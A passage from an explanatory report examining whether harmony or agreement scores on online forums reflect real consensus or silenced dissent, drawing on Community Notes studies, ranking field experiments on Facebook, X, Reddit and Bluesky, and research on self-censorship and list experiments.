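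*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) avoided much of this problem by comparing 1,614 notes from its own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, which reverses Purnell's result. But the AI had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes tended to arrive later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes). Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18), but the share that would qualify for display did not differ significantly. Raters therefore seem to like AI notes a little more than human notes on the same post, but not enough to explain a twofold difference.

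Purnell also reports that 88.8% of AI notes with a final verdict were helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. This measure leaves out undecided notes, including those the system held back because their support was too one-sided. An operator who used it as an agreement score would discard many of the disagreements.

### Whether tuning for approval makes notes bland

Raters' reasons don't suggest that AI notes say very little, though a writer that discards whatever people might dislike could end up doing so. In Purnell's data, 72% of people who rated AI notes helpful said that the note addressed the claim, compared with 65% for human notes. Among unhelpful ratings, complaints that a note missed key points were slightly less common for AI notes, and complaints about opinion or speculation were much less common (28% compared with 39%).

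In about half of the unhelpful ratings of AI notes, raters said that the note wasn't needed, compared with 42% for human notes. Some AI notes fact-checked obvious jokes. AI writers classified the post as misleading in every note, while human writers did so in 82% of theirs. Purnell says X's software gives AI writers no other choice, but X's developer documentation lists "not misleading" as an option. AI writers have nothing to gain from choosing it anyway, because X doesn't display such notes.

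It is harder to tell whether AI writers avoid contested claims. They did well on politics in Purnell's data, but success rates cover only the notes they submitted. Before drafting, Community Writer predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note. Its largest feed included 73.4% of the posts that displayed a human-written note. Filtering by this prediction cut that share to 55.8%, dropping about a quarter of the posts in the feed where a human note succeeded. X's breakdown by topic covers only displayed notes, not the posts and drafts the software discarded, so outsiders can't tell whether the software drops contested subjects. X does report that human notes often do well on subjects that change quickly or need nuance, and that 30% of posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal.

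On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters in Li and Bakker's study scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Because the bridging formula counts moderates' approval almost entirely as helpfulness, a writer could raise its score without winning over everyone. The study does not show that tuning caused this pattern, but an operator should check approval on each side before describing a higher score as broader agreement.

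Human raters can reject bad AI notes, but rating can't make up for notes that were never written. This matters more when a few programs supply half of the notes people see. Mahadevan reports in *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers* that most of the leading bots use Grok, the model from X's parent company. These bots may overlook the same things, and an error in X's filters could affect more of the displayed notes than an error by any one volunteer.

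### What identity checks cost dissenters

Checking identities makes fake accounts more expensive. X told a Canadian parliamentary committee that contributors need a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, according to openparliament.ca. These requirements also exclude some real people. A resident who joins the town forum because officers stopped her son last week would have to wait six months to rate notes about it. Until then, only long-standing members, who may be happier with the police, could rate them.

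Stricter checks have more drawbacks. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, that millions of people lack identification, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They suggest letting people verify themselves but post anonymously. Meta's *Community Notes* partly does this by requiring a verified phone number or two-factor authentication while keeping contributors anonymous to readers. Anonymity to readers would not reassure east-side residents if the council ran the checks, because the council also oversees the services they complain about. An independent body could confirm that someone lives in the town and issue a one-time code, without telling the council who used it.

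A platform can also avoid manipulation by not offering the system where the risk is highest. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, advised the company to initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, and not to introduce notes during crises or long conflicts. In those places, insecurity and poor internet access can prevent some groups from taking part, so an apparent agreement might exclude them. But withholding notes also prevents people there from using them to challenge false claims by their own government or by armed groups.

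### What limits on AI writers cost dissenters

Quotas stop one program from flooding the raters and leave people free to write what they like. But a quota based on success can push AI writers away from difficult subjects. Suppose two AI writers each match the June average for notes on their subject. The one that covers scams has 27% of its notes displayed and can probably write hundreds a day. The one that covers elections has 7% displayed, so it cannot reach the 10% hit rate that allows 50 a day. X could reduce this pressure by comparing each writer with others on the same subject.

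A ban on AI text would hurt people who use it to take part. Schroeder and colleagues point out that an openly disclosed AI assistant could help someone who lacks time or fluency in the language. If the mother drafts her complaint in another language and has software translate it, the complaint is still hers. The forum should limit how many posts an operator can automate without restricting how residents write theirs.

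### Mistaking a real campaign for a fake one

Detecting coordination carries the greatest risk for organized minorities, because they do coordinate. Suppose 60 east-side residents meet in a church hall to discuss the police stops. Most of them open forum accounts that evening over the hall's internet connection. They rate a note that calls the current policy fair as unhelpful, and post complaints based on the same template. Because the accounts are new, share a connection and post similar text, they look to a detector like one person with a script.

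Before the meeting, 140 of 200 raters (70%) had approved of the note. With the 60 new ratings, approval falls to 54%. If moderators remove the new accounts as fake, approval returns to 70% and the complaints disappear. In trying to prevent manipulation, the council will have suppressed a real conflict and manufactured a consensus.

A fairly accurate detector can often mistake real campaigns for fake ones. Suppose residents run 200 real campaigns over several years and outsiders run 10 fake ones. A detector that catches 90% of the fake campaigns and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones will flag 9 fake campaigns and 10 real ones. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to resemble real grassroots movements, which would make real and fake campaigns even harder to tell apart. They also warn that people could falsely accuse opponents of being bots.

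Some defenses avoid judging individual accounts. The forum could show each rater a random selection of notes, so that no group can concentrate on the note it cares about. This is fairly easy to do, but it also scatters real minorities. If 20 of 500 raters use wheelchairs and the forum asks 50 people about a crossing, on average only two of the 50 will know about the curb.

The forum could also track how often notes from each side appear. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, an attack cut the share of targeted notes displayed from about 20% to about 1%, with hardly any change on the other side. The council could use such a gap to decide what to investigate, without removing anyone, though the gap wouldn't prove an attack because one side might have written worse notes. Someone outside the rating system would need to label which side each note favors, because the software's own estimates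 can be inaccurate.

When a campaign looks suspicious, the council should leave its posts up while the residents behind it confirm, through the independent body, that they are separate people. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to tell people promptly when a system flags them and to have a way to correct mistakes. If the 60 accounts turn out to be real, the forum should count them, even though they organized. It can still publish the result with the campaign (54%) and without it (70%), and say that 60 residents took part in the campaign.

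## Testing a harmony objective on real users

Before the council changes its forum for everyone, it could try a new ranking on some residents and compare them with residents who keep the old one. Researchers who ran tests like this on large platforms found that ranking can make people feel slightly warmer toward political opponents, but they learned much less about whether anyone stopped speaking up.

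### How a field experiment on ranking works

Outside researchers can't change a platform's ranking, so they ask volunteers to install a browser extension. When a volunteer opens a feed, the extension intercepts the posts the platform has sent, passes them to the researchers' server, and displays them in a new order. The researchers randomly assign volunteers to see either the new order or the original. The groups should therefore start out alike, so a clear difference between them later is probably due to the ranking.

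The researchers survey both groups before and after the change. One common question is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between a person's ratings of their own side and the other side measures affective polarization.

Suppose the gap averages 40 degrees in both groups in August. By an election in November, it has grown to 43 degrees in the control group and 41.5 in the group with the new ranking. The estimated effect is a reduction of 1.5 degrees, even though both groups became more polarized. Without a control group, the operator would have concluded that the new ranking widened the gap.

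Careful researchers also preregister the study, which means that before they see any results, they publish which outcomes they will test. This makes it harder to pick out only the flattering outcomes afterward.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five new rankings with the default ones on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment followed 9,386 people in the United States from September 2024 to February 2025, around a presidential election. The researchers chose three of the rankings through a peer-reviewed competition and added two of their own, which Google's Jigsaw partly funded. The server took the same half second to return every group's feed, including the control group's, because a slower feed might itself have changed how people behaved.

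*Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by six equally weighted qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. Experimental classifiers in Perspective scored each quality. The researchers had planned to include nuance too, but dropped it because its classifier mostly measured comment length.

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the same six qualities and subtracted points for hostile ones, such as insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage. The mother's post about her son could gain up to 1/6 of a point for telling a personal story and lose up to 1/18 for moral outrage, so outrage alone would not outweigh a high score for the story. But a high score for fearmongering could subtract 1/6 and cancel that gain. Perspective is closing, so an operator who wants to copy either ranking will need other classifiers.

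*Challenging Stereotypes* removed the most political fifth of each batch of posts and replaced it with posts that defied political expectations, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the replacements from a preselected list of sources. The researchers excluded posts that the model rated as outrage bait, very pessimistic or strongly partisan.

*Diverse Approval* came closest to bridging-based ranking. It replaced posts about politics or social issues with ones that GPT-4o-mini predicted both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. If less than 15% of a batch was political, it added more such posts. No actual Republicans or Democrats rated the posts, and the researchers did not systematically validate the model's predictions.

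*Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to what each person had been reading, and removed nothing. Moderate outlets had half the weight, and left-leaning and right-leaning outlets had a quarter each. The added posts made up at most 15% of what someone saw in a day.

### What the five rankings changed

An index of affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings, compared with the control group. A shift of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile.

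The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 degrees, narrowed by 1.5 degrees, or less than 4%. Stray and colleagues compare this to reversing two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, which is correct at the usual estimate of 0.6 degrees a year. The thermometer result by itself is significant only at the 10% level, so it is less certain than the result for the whole index.

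People felt slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own. The two changes were about equal, and neither was significant on its own. An operator should report them separately, because people can become less polarized simply by thinking less of their own side.

The researchers had preregistered ten primary outcomes. If a ranking had no effect on ten independent outcomes, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test. The polarization result has a *p*-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple outcomes. In its favor, the estimates for all five rankings are in the same direction.

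Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (roughly 7%) and 0.20 on Reddit (roughly 11%), and rose by 0.32 on X (roughly 11%). Participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it could not change what people saw on their phones.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index covering whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they thought was bad for the world. There was no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence.

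Stray and colleagues also report that general social trust rose by 1.7 points out of 100, which would be good evidence of cohesion. But the questionnaire they print runs from 0 for "most people can be trusted" to 100 for "you can't be too careful", so a higher number means more trust only if they reversed the scale, and they don't mention doing so.

The individual results for polarization and experience are below, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks those that are significant at the 5% level.

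| Ranking | Affective polarization | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* |

Only two rankings significantly reduced polarization, but they may not have worked better than the other three. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.018, so even the difference between Diverse Approval and Add News could be due to chance.

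The two rankings that did little besides reward bridging had the smallest estimates. Diverse Approval began about a month after the rankings based on Perspective, so it had less time to work before the November survey. These results are weak evidence against bridging, but an operator shouldn't assume that raising a bridging score will by itself make people less hostile.

Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarization and the largest drop in users' reported experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news may upset people, and that posts from accounts they don't follow may displace posts they value. If the council judged rankings by polarization alone, it could easily choose Add News without noticing the drop in experience.

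### Ten days on X

An earlier experiment tested a more direct approach by changing how often people on X saw hostile political posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2025.

A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices, and marked the post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. A post in which a resident said only that she distrusted the authorities would therefore not count as hostile.

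The researchers ran two experiments in parallel in the summer of 2024, each with its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study. After three days with the normal feed, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one treatment group for a week. For the other treatment group, it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics.

Moving hostile posts down reduced exposure to them by 91%, and participants rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer afterward (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding hostile posts raised exposure by 23% and made ratings 2.48 degrees colder. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while using the feed, but this difference had disappeared by the post-study survey. Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave answers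 they thought the researchers wanted.

Stray and colleagues describe this result as similar to their own 1.5 degrees, but Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap between the parties. If about half of that change came from warmer feelings toward opponents, the comparable figure is closer to 0.7 degrees. The six-month experiment therefore found a smaller effect on how people regard opponents, though it also tested different rankings.

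### Eight weeks on Bluesky

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026) used Bluesky, which lets anyone build a feed, so it didn't require a browser extension. Brady submitted the study to *Nature* as a Registered Report, so reviewers judged the plan before the experiment and the results afterward.

The researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, "diversified extremity," also started from predicted engagement. It then moved political posts down if they were toxic or came from someone who had posted more than five times that day, and up if they were constructive.

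According to Northwestern University, the engagement feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. After the election, its users also enjoyed Bluesky more. These percentages describe what people saw, so they are not comparable with the changes in feelings that the other two experiments measured.

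The control group was especially useful because Bluesky was changing. Daily activity grew more than tenfold between August and December, and accounts that joined from September onward expressed somewhat more outrage. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the newcomers' outrage could have looked like an effect of a feed.

Asking users how toxic a site is can lead an operator to prefer the more toxic feed. Before the election, people with the engagement feed put the level of toxic political content on Bluesky 3.75 percentage points lower than people with the chronological feed did, although they were seeing more of it.

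The diversified feed also showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, even though it moved such posts up. Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. About 10% of the posts that the classifier called constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed promoted. Frequent posters wrote more constructive and more toxic posts than other people, so penalizing frequent posters removed some reasoned commentary. In the town, a resident who carefully documented every police stop she saw could lose readers under the same rule.

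### Did anyone speak less?

Piccardi and colleagues report in the preprint that neither experiment significantly changed how much people posted, replied or used X. That is reassuring, but the test was not very precise. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of what they viewed, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and this 38% drop was not significant. The researchers expect any real effect to be small, but a study that can't distinguish a drop that large from chance can't rule out a modest loss of speech either.

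On Bluesky, the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared compared with the other feeds. But participants had agreed to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, and the researchers excluded anyone who did not engage in at least five of the eight weeks. Someone who stopped writing could stay in the study by continuing to like posts. The researchers also filled in missing survey answers with the average for that person's feed, which assumes that people who stopped answering felt the same as those who continued. Dropout rates were similar in all three groups.

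Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments by their participants. So far, they have reported only total engagement (likes, shares and other actions), which fell on Facebook and rose on X. A companion study will report the average toxicity of what people wrote, but that figure could improve because the angriest people stopped writing. A count of the political posts participants wrote would be more useful here, and the researchers have the data for it, but it is not among the outcomes they list.

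The sample may also be missing the people who matter most, those who already hide their political views. The researchers approached more than 250,000 people and kept 3.7% of them. People who hide their views are probably less willing to install software that records everything they read and write.

### Did contested topics disappear?

In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, politics made up 32% of what people saw at first, and a third of those posts were hostile. If the posts that replaced the hostile ones had the usual mix of subjects, politics would have fallen to about 25% of the feed. The preprint's main results don't show how many political posts people saw or which subjects appeared less often.

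Brady and colleagues compared the subjects of posts in the three feeds and found similar politicians, places and organizations in all of them, though the names that the engagement and diversified feeds had in common appeared more often in the engagement feed. They also used software to sort about 497,000 political and social posts by topic, but 68% did not fit any topic cleanly. Of the rest, 79% fell into one broad topic that covered Trump, Harris, Gaza and Ukraine, so a feed could drop most posts about Gaza without much change in that topic's total.

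Stray and colleagues leave the count of political posts people saw to the companion study. Even that count might be of little use in judging Diverse Approval, which kept up the volume of political posts by replacing them with other political posts it predicted both parties would like. From 14 November, it also filtered city and state politics out of the replacements. In the town, a feed like this could contain many political posts but none about the police stops.

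### Did minority users fare differently?

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between the subgroups they had planned to compare, including Democrats and Republicans. This result concerns people's feelings toward the other party, so it doesn't show whether everyone kept posting equally.

Stray and colleagues compared participants by race, gender and party. Polarization fell by the same amount among white participants as among everyone else. But on X, engagement rose by about 0.56 actions a day among white participants, while the estimate for everyone else was 0.17 and not statistically significant. Combining all other participants into one group could hide differences between them, such as a loss among Black users offset by a gain among Hispanic users.

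The rankings had no significant effect on news knowledge overall, but that average combined estimates in opposite directions. When the researchers split the sample by party, the estimate was −0.15 standard deviations for non-Democrats and +0.05 for Democrats.

These differences may not all be effects of the rankings. Seven of the 24 comparisons of survey outcomes differed at the 5% level, where about one would be expected by chance. But the description of the survey model does not make clear whether it allowed each group's answers to change separately over time. The news questions also changed between surveys, and Democrats may have found the later ones easier.

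Bluesky's users lean left, so Republicans are the political minority there. The headline percentages average all users together, so an operator considering a similar feed should check the results for its Republican users separately.

### What a short test cannot show

All three experiments changed what a small number of people saw, while the people writing the posts kept posting as usual. A senator with millions of followers had no reason to write differently because a few thousand of them had installed an extension. If a whole platform adopted the ranking, people who depend on an audience would learn which posts it ranks highly.

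Stray and colleagues expect this to help, because journalists and politicians might write more constructively. They also think six months was long enough for readers to adjust, which industry experience suggests takes about three months. Both ideas are reasonable, but writers could also learn to put a personal story in front of an attack, or avoid subjects that lose them readers. An experiment that doesn't change writers' incentives can't show which response would be more common.

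The tests also involved very little optimization. The researchers wrote five rankings and measured them, whereas a company might try hundreds of versions and keep the best. If it tested 100 useless versions, each with the same standard error as these five, the best one would appear, by luck alone, to reduce polarization by about 0.045 standard deviations, as much as Add News. The company should test the winner again on new people before believing the result.

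Small losses also add up. If each update cuts political posting by 1%, no ordinary test will detect the drop, but after 40 updates political posting will have fallen by a third.

The easiest gains may also run out. Piccardi and colleagues gained about two degrees by moving nearly all the hostile posts out of sight, so a company that wanted four might start demoting ordinary political arguments.

### A test plan for an operator

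A forum with 1,000 users is too small for this kind of test. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, an operator needs about 17,000 people in each group, or about 6,000 if people's earlier survey answers strongly predict their later ones. Suppose instead that a company runs forums for 200 towns, including this one. The thresholds in this plan are illustrative, and the company should set its own before the test begins.

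The company should assign whole towns at random, 100 to the new ranking and 100 to the old one. Everyone who writes on a town's forum will then face the same incentives, so the test can also measure how writers adapt. Assigning towns requires more people than assigning individuals, because neighbors tend to resemble one another.

The primary outcome should be something the ranking does not optimize, such as how warmly residents feel toward people on the other side of local disputes. The company should survey a random sample of everyone who had an account at the start, including people who have since left. It should report feelings toward each side separately. Surveys can also help detect hidden opinions, but that takes special methods.

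One guardrail metric should be the number of residents who write about a contested subject each month. Counting people rather than posts keeps a few prolific writers from hiding the loss of many others. The company should divide this number by the number of residents who had accounts at the start of the test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 residents write about police stops, and then 200 residents leave, including 40 of those writers. The remaining 60 writers are 7.5% of current users but 6% of the original ones, and the lower figure better reflects the loss of writers.

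This guardrail should pass only if the results rule out a serious loss. If the company will accept a drop of at most 5%, an estimate of −2% with a confidence interval from −9% to +5% fails, even though the drop isn't statistically significant. An interval from −4% to +1% passes.

Another guardrail should protect discussion of disputed subjects. Before the test, residents in each town should list the subjects they argue about, such as police stops, school closures and parking. The company can then track how many posts people write and see on each subject, counting criticism and support separately. No subject should lose more than 20% of its posts or views compared with the towns that keep the old ranking. Discussion may also fall because a town has settled a dispute, so someone should check for that before blaming the ranking.

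People should also check the software's labels by hand during the test. When Brady and colleagues checked their classifier for posts about social groups, it agreed with human judgments only 62% of the time. They replaced it with one that reached 80%.

The company should name the subgroups in advance. In this town, they would include east-side residents and people who have complained about the police. If a group makes up 5% of users, the margin of error on its estimates will be about 4.5 times as large as for all users. The company may need to survey more of the group's members or combine results from similar groups in several towns. If the results are still too uncertain, it should say that it does not know whether the group was harmed.

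The main test should last at least a year, so that writers have time to adapt and residents go through a full cycle of local arguments. If the company then adopts the new ranking, it should keep the old one in perhaps 20 randomly chosen towns for as long as it adjusts the new one. Comparing the other towns with these can reveal the combined effect of many small updates.

The stopping rule should define what will end the test early. For example, the company could return to the old ranking if the number of people writing about contested subjects falls by more than 10%, overall or in any named subgroup. The company will probably check every month, and 12 independent checks at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. A 0.5% level for each check reduces that to about 6% for each measure.

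The company shouldn't end the test early because of good results, since a conflict score can look best just after opponents lose contact with each other. Someone outside the team that designed the ranking should decide whether to stop the test because of harm, since that team will find it hardest to give up a score that is still improving.

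## Checking whether quiet means agreement or silence

The company's test needs a comparison group, but many operators already have a high harmony score and nothing to compare it with. The town's forum may have been quiet for years before anyone asks why. Its members might agree, not care about the disputed subjects, or be afraid to speak, and the forum's logs could look much the same in each case.

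### Why a well-run group can look worse

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, explains that she found the opposite. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals, using daily chart reviews, visits and confidential reports. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. More errors were detected in units where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching and their working relationships more highly, and both correlations were 0.74.

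Edmondson argued that the number of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Suppose staff in one unit make ten errors and report two, while staff in another make six and report five. The second unit is safer, but its reported error count is two and a half times as high.

Some of her evidence supports this. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial." The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because somebody volunteered them, and 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in patients' charts.

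With only eight units, the difference between those two correlations could easily be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the ones they revealed, so the study does not establish that open units were safer. But it is a good reason to compare any count that depends on people speaking up with one that doesn't. The town's police records provide the second kind, the number of people officers stopped.

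### How opposition stays hidden

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used preference falsification to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. In his model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing two benefits, reputation and integrity. Reputation improves as more people support the same side, and integrity is highest when a person's public position matches their private one. The outcome doesn't affect the choice, because each person has too little influence to change it. People who dislike a government may therefore support it in public while the opposition looks weak, which makes the opposition look even weaker.

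Suppose ten residents dislike the town's policy on police stops. One complains regardless of what others do. Two will complain once they see two complaints, and the other seven need to see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine respectively. The forum stays at one complaint indefinitely. Then a visitor adds a second complaint, and soon all ten residents have complained. An agreement score would have fallen sharply even though nobody's private opinion changed.

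Iran is Kuran's main example. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position to be very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest.

The theory is hard to test because nobody had a reliable record of what Iranians privately thought, and almost any sudden change fits it in hindsight. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran gave Brexit and Donald Trump's election as further examples, though pollsters can also miss a result because they sampled the wrong people. His model also implies that public dissent can be insincere, because some people who privately prefer the government will join the opposition once it looks likely to win. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a sudden wave of complaints reveals what everyone privately thinks.

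In 1974, Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a more gradual process, which she called the spiral of silence. People who sense that their opinion is unpopular keep quiet, which makes it look even less popular and discourages others who share it. The pressure can also come from a minority. Middle Tennessee State University's *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence* describes speakers who learn to stay quiet after vigorous criticism from an aggressive minority.

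*The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. It found a small correlation, 0.10, between how much support people thought their opinion had and how willing they were to express it. If half of a group felt supported and half of it spoke up, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that 55% of those who felt supported spoke, compared with 45% of the others.

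The effect was no weaker online. It was largest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbors about issues that affected them directly. On the same assumptions, that would mean 67% compared with 33%. Arguments about police stops on a town forum are similar, so the council should take the larger figure seriously.

These correlations don't establish that silence builds up over time, as the word "spiral" implies. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, points out that few studies have tested this. He surveyed people three times about unemployment and found support for a link between changes in the opinion climate and changes in what people were willing to say. His study covered only one subject, and a group that is quiet today may have been just as quiet from the start.

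### What surveys of self-censorship measure

In 1954, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer wanted to know whether Senator Joseph McCarthy's pursuit of suspected Communists had frightened people into silence. He asked Americans whether they felt as free to speak their minds as they used to. Gibson and Sutherland's *Keeping Your Mouth Shut* reports that the share who felt less free rose from 13% that year to 46% in 2020. In Germany, where the survey question was different, the share of people who felt free to express political opinions fell from 83% in 1971 to 45% in 2021.

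*Reluctance to Speak Your Mind* (Gibson, 2025) compares surveys from 1987 and 2022 that asked people about expressing their political views in five settings, such as among family or in public.

| | 1987 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Free to speak in all five settings | 72.0% | 23.5% |
| Reluctant in all five settings | 5.6% | 27.4% |
| White Americans reluctant with co-workers | 12.8% | 57.3% |
| Black Americans reluctant with co-workers | 23.1% | 43.9% |

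In 1987, Black Americans were more reluctant to speak than white Americans, but by 2022 white Americans were the more reluctant group. Older Black Americans were more cautious than younger ones in 1987, whereas in 2022 younger people of both races were more cautious than their elders.

Both measures have weaknesses. Stouffer's question asks people to compare themselves with their own past, so someone who has never felt free can truthfully answer "as free as I used to be." Some people in 1954 may also have been too afraid to admit their fear to an interviewer. *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, a post about the research on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, cautions that people have different ideas of what being free to speak your mind means. Gibson's questions were worded slightly differently in the two surveys, and the 2022 figures count any degree of worry as reluctance. Wording alone is unlikely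 to explain an increase as large as the one in the table, but neither survey checked whether people actually stayed silent.

Findings differ on who self-censors. Gibson and Sutherland's *Americans Are Self-Censoring at Record Rates* reported almost no difference between Democrats (39%) and Republicans (40%), or between left and right. Gibson later wrote that his academic study with Sutherland found more self-censorship among conservatives, but his own 2022 survey found little variation by ideology. The link with education is more consistent. In the earlier essay, 27% of people without a high school diploma self-censored, compared with 45% of those who had spent at least a few years in college.

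The cause is also uncertain. Self-censorship and affective polarization in the United States have risen together for decades, but any two things that rise over the same period will correlate. Gibson found no link between how polarized a person was and how reluctant they were to speak, in either 1987 or 2020. He thinks the hostility around people matters more than their own. This is plausible, though he had no measure of the groups his respondents belonged to. A national percentage is therefore a poor guide to the town's forum, and an auditor has to ask its members about a particular subject.

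### Comparing anonymous and public opinion

An audit should begin with one disputed policy, such as the one on police stops. An auditor independent of the council should survey everyone who had an account a year earlier, including those who have left. For the first check, the auditor asks people anonymously whether they oppose the policy, then counts how many have said so on the forum.

Here is an invented comparison of two forums that look equally harmonious.

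| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts flagged as hostile | 1% | 1% |
| Privately oppose the policy | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
| Publicly oppose the policy | 300 (30%) | 40 (4%) |
| Public dissent ÷ private dissent | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Three-quarters of the opponents in Forum A have spoken, without much hostility, while nine out of ten in Forum B have said nothing. The difference is too large to be sampling error. If the auditor surveyed 200 members of each forum, the margin of error on the 40% would be about 7 points, so Forum A's ratio would be between about 0.64 and 0.90 and Forum B's between about 0.09 and 0.12.

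A low ratio doesn't prove that people are afraid, because many of Forum B's opponents may not care enough to post. The auditor can start by calculating the same ratio for supporters. If 60 of the 600 members who privately support the policy have said so publicly, their ratio is also 0.10, and the forum probably isn't where people discuss the policy. If 450 have, their ratio is 0.75, and something is holding back opponents in particular.

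The survey should also ask how much the policy matters to people. If only 100 of the 400 opponents care about it, and all 40 who spoke are among them, the ratio among those who care is 0.40. If 300 care, the ratio is 0.13, which is much harder to explain as indifference. But some people will say they don't care because that is less embarrassing than admitting they are afraid.

An auditor can test whether fear keeps members quiet by sending everyone a short comment box about the policy and randomly assigning each member's comment to appear with their name or anonymously. The two versions take the same effort, so indifferent people should mostly ignore both. If 5% of members criticize the policy under their names and 6% do so anonymously, fear of being identified probably has little to do with the silence. If the anonymous figure is 25%, fear has a lot to do with it. The test can't reveal the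 views of people who think nobody will act on their comments, because they have no reason to use either version.

The comparison fails if people don't trust the survey. Suppose 40% of Forum B's members oppose the policy but only 10% dare to say so, even anonymously. The ratio then rises from 0.10 to 0.40, and the forum looks healthier because its members are more afraid.

### List experiments

A list experiment lets people reveal an opinion without stating it. Suppose the auditor randomly divides 400 members into two groups of 200. The first group sees three harmless statements:

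- I visited the library this month.
- I own a bicycle.
- I would like longer market hours.

Each member is randomly assigned to one of two groups and reports how many statements on a list apply to them, but not which ones. The second group sees the same statements as the first, plus "I oppose the policy on police stops." If the first group averages 1.5 statements and the second averages 1.9, the extra 0.4 should come from the added statement because the groups were assigned at random. This means that about 40% of members oppose the policy.

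If someone answers "two", the auditor can't tell which two statements apply. Someone to whom all four apply loses this protection, so the harmless statements should rarely all be true of the same person.

However, these estimates are very imprecise. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, reviewed 30 years of list experiments and calculated that estimates from a typical one have about 14 times the variance of estimates from a direct question. A list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the precision of asking 2,000 people directly. With the typical values from their review, the example with 400 members has a margin of error of about 18 points, so opposition could be anywhere from 22% to 58%. Asking the same 400 people directly would give a margin of about 5 points.

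Whether a list experiment is worth running depends on how much people lie when asked directly. Blair and colleagues found that direct answers were usually off by less than 10 points, and by close to zero on some subjects. The error was larger for political support under authoritarian governments, which people overstated by an average of 14.2 points across 21 studies, according to the paper's *Errata*. This is some of the better evidence for Kuran's theory because it measures preference falsification before any revolt. By the corrected calculation, a list experiment with 1,000 people is better than asking directly only if the direct answers are off by more than 5.6 points.

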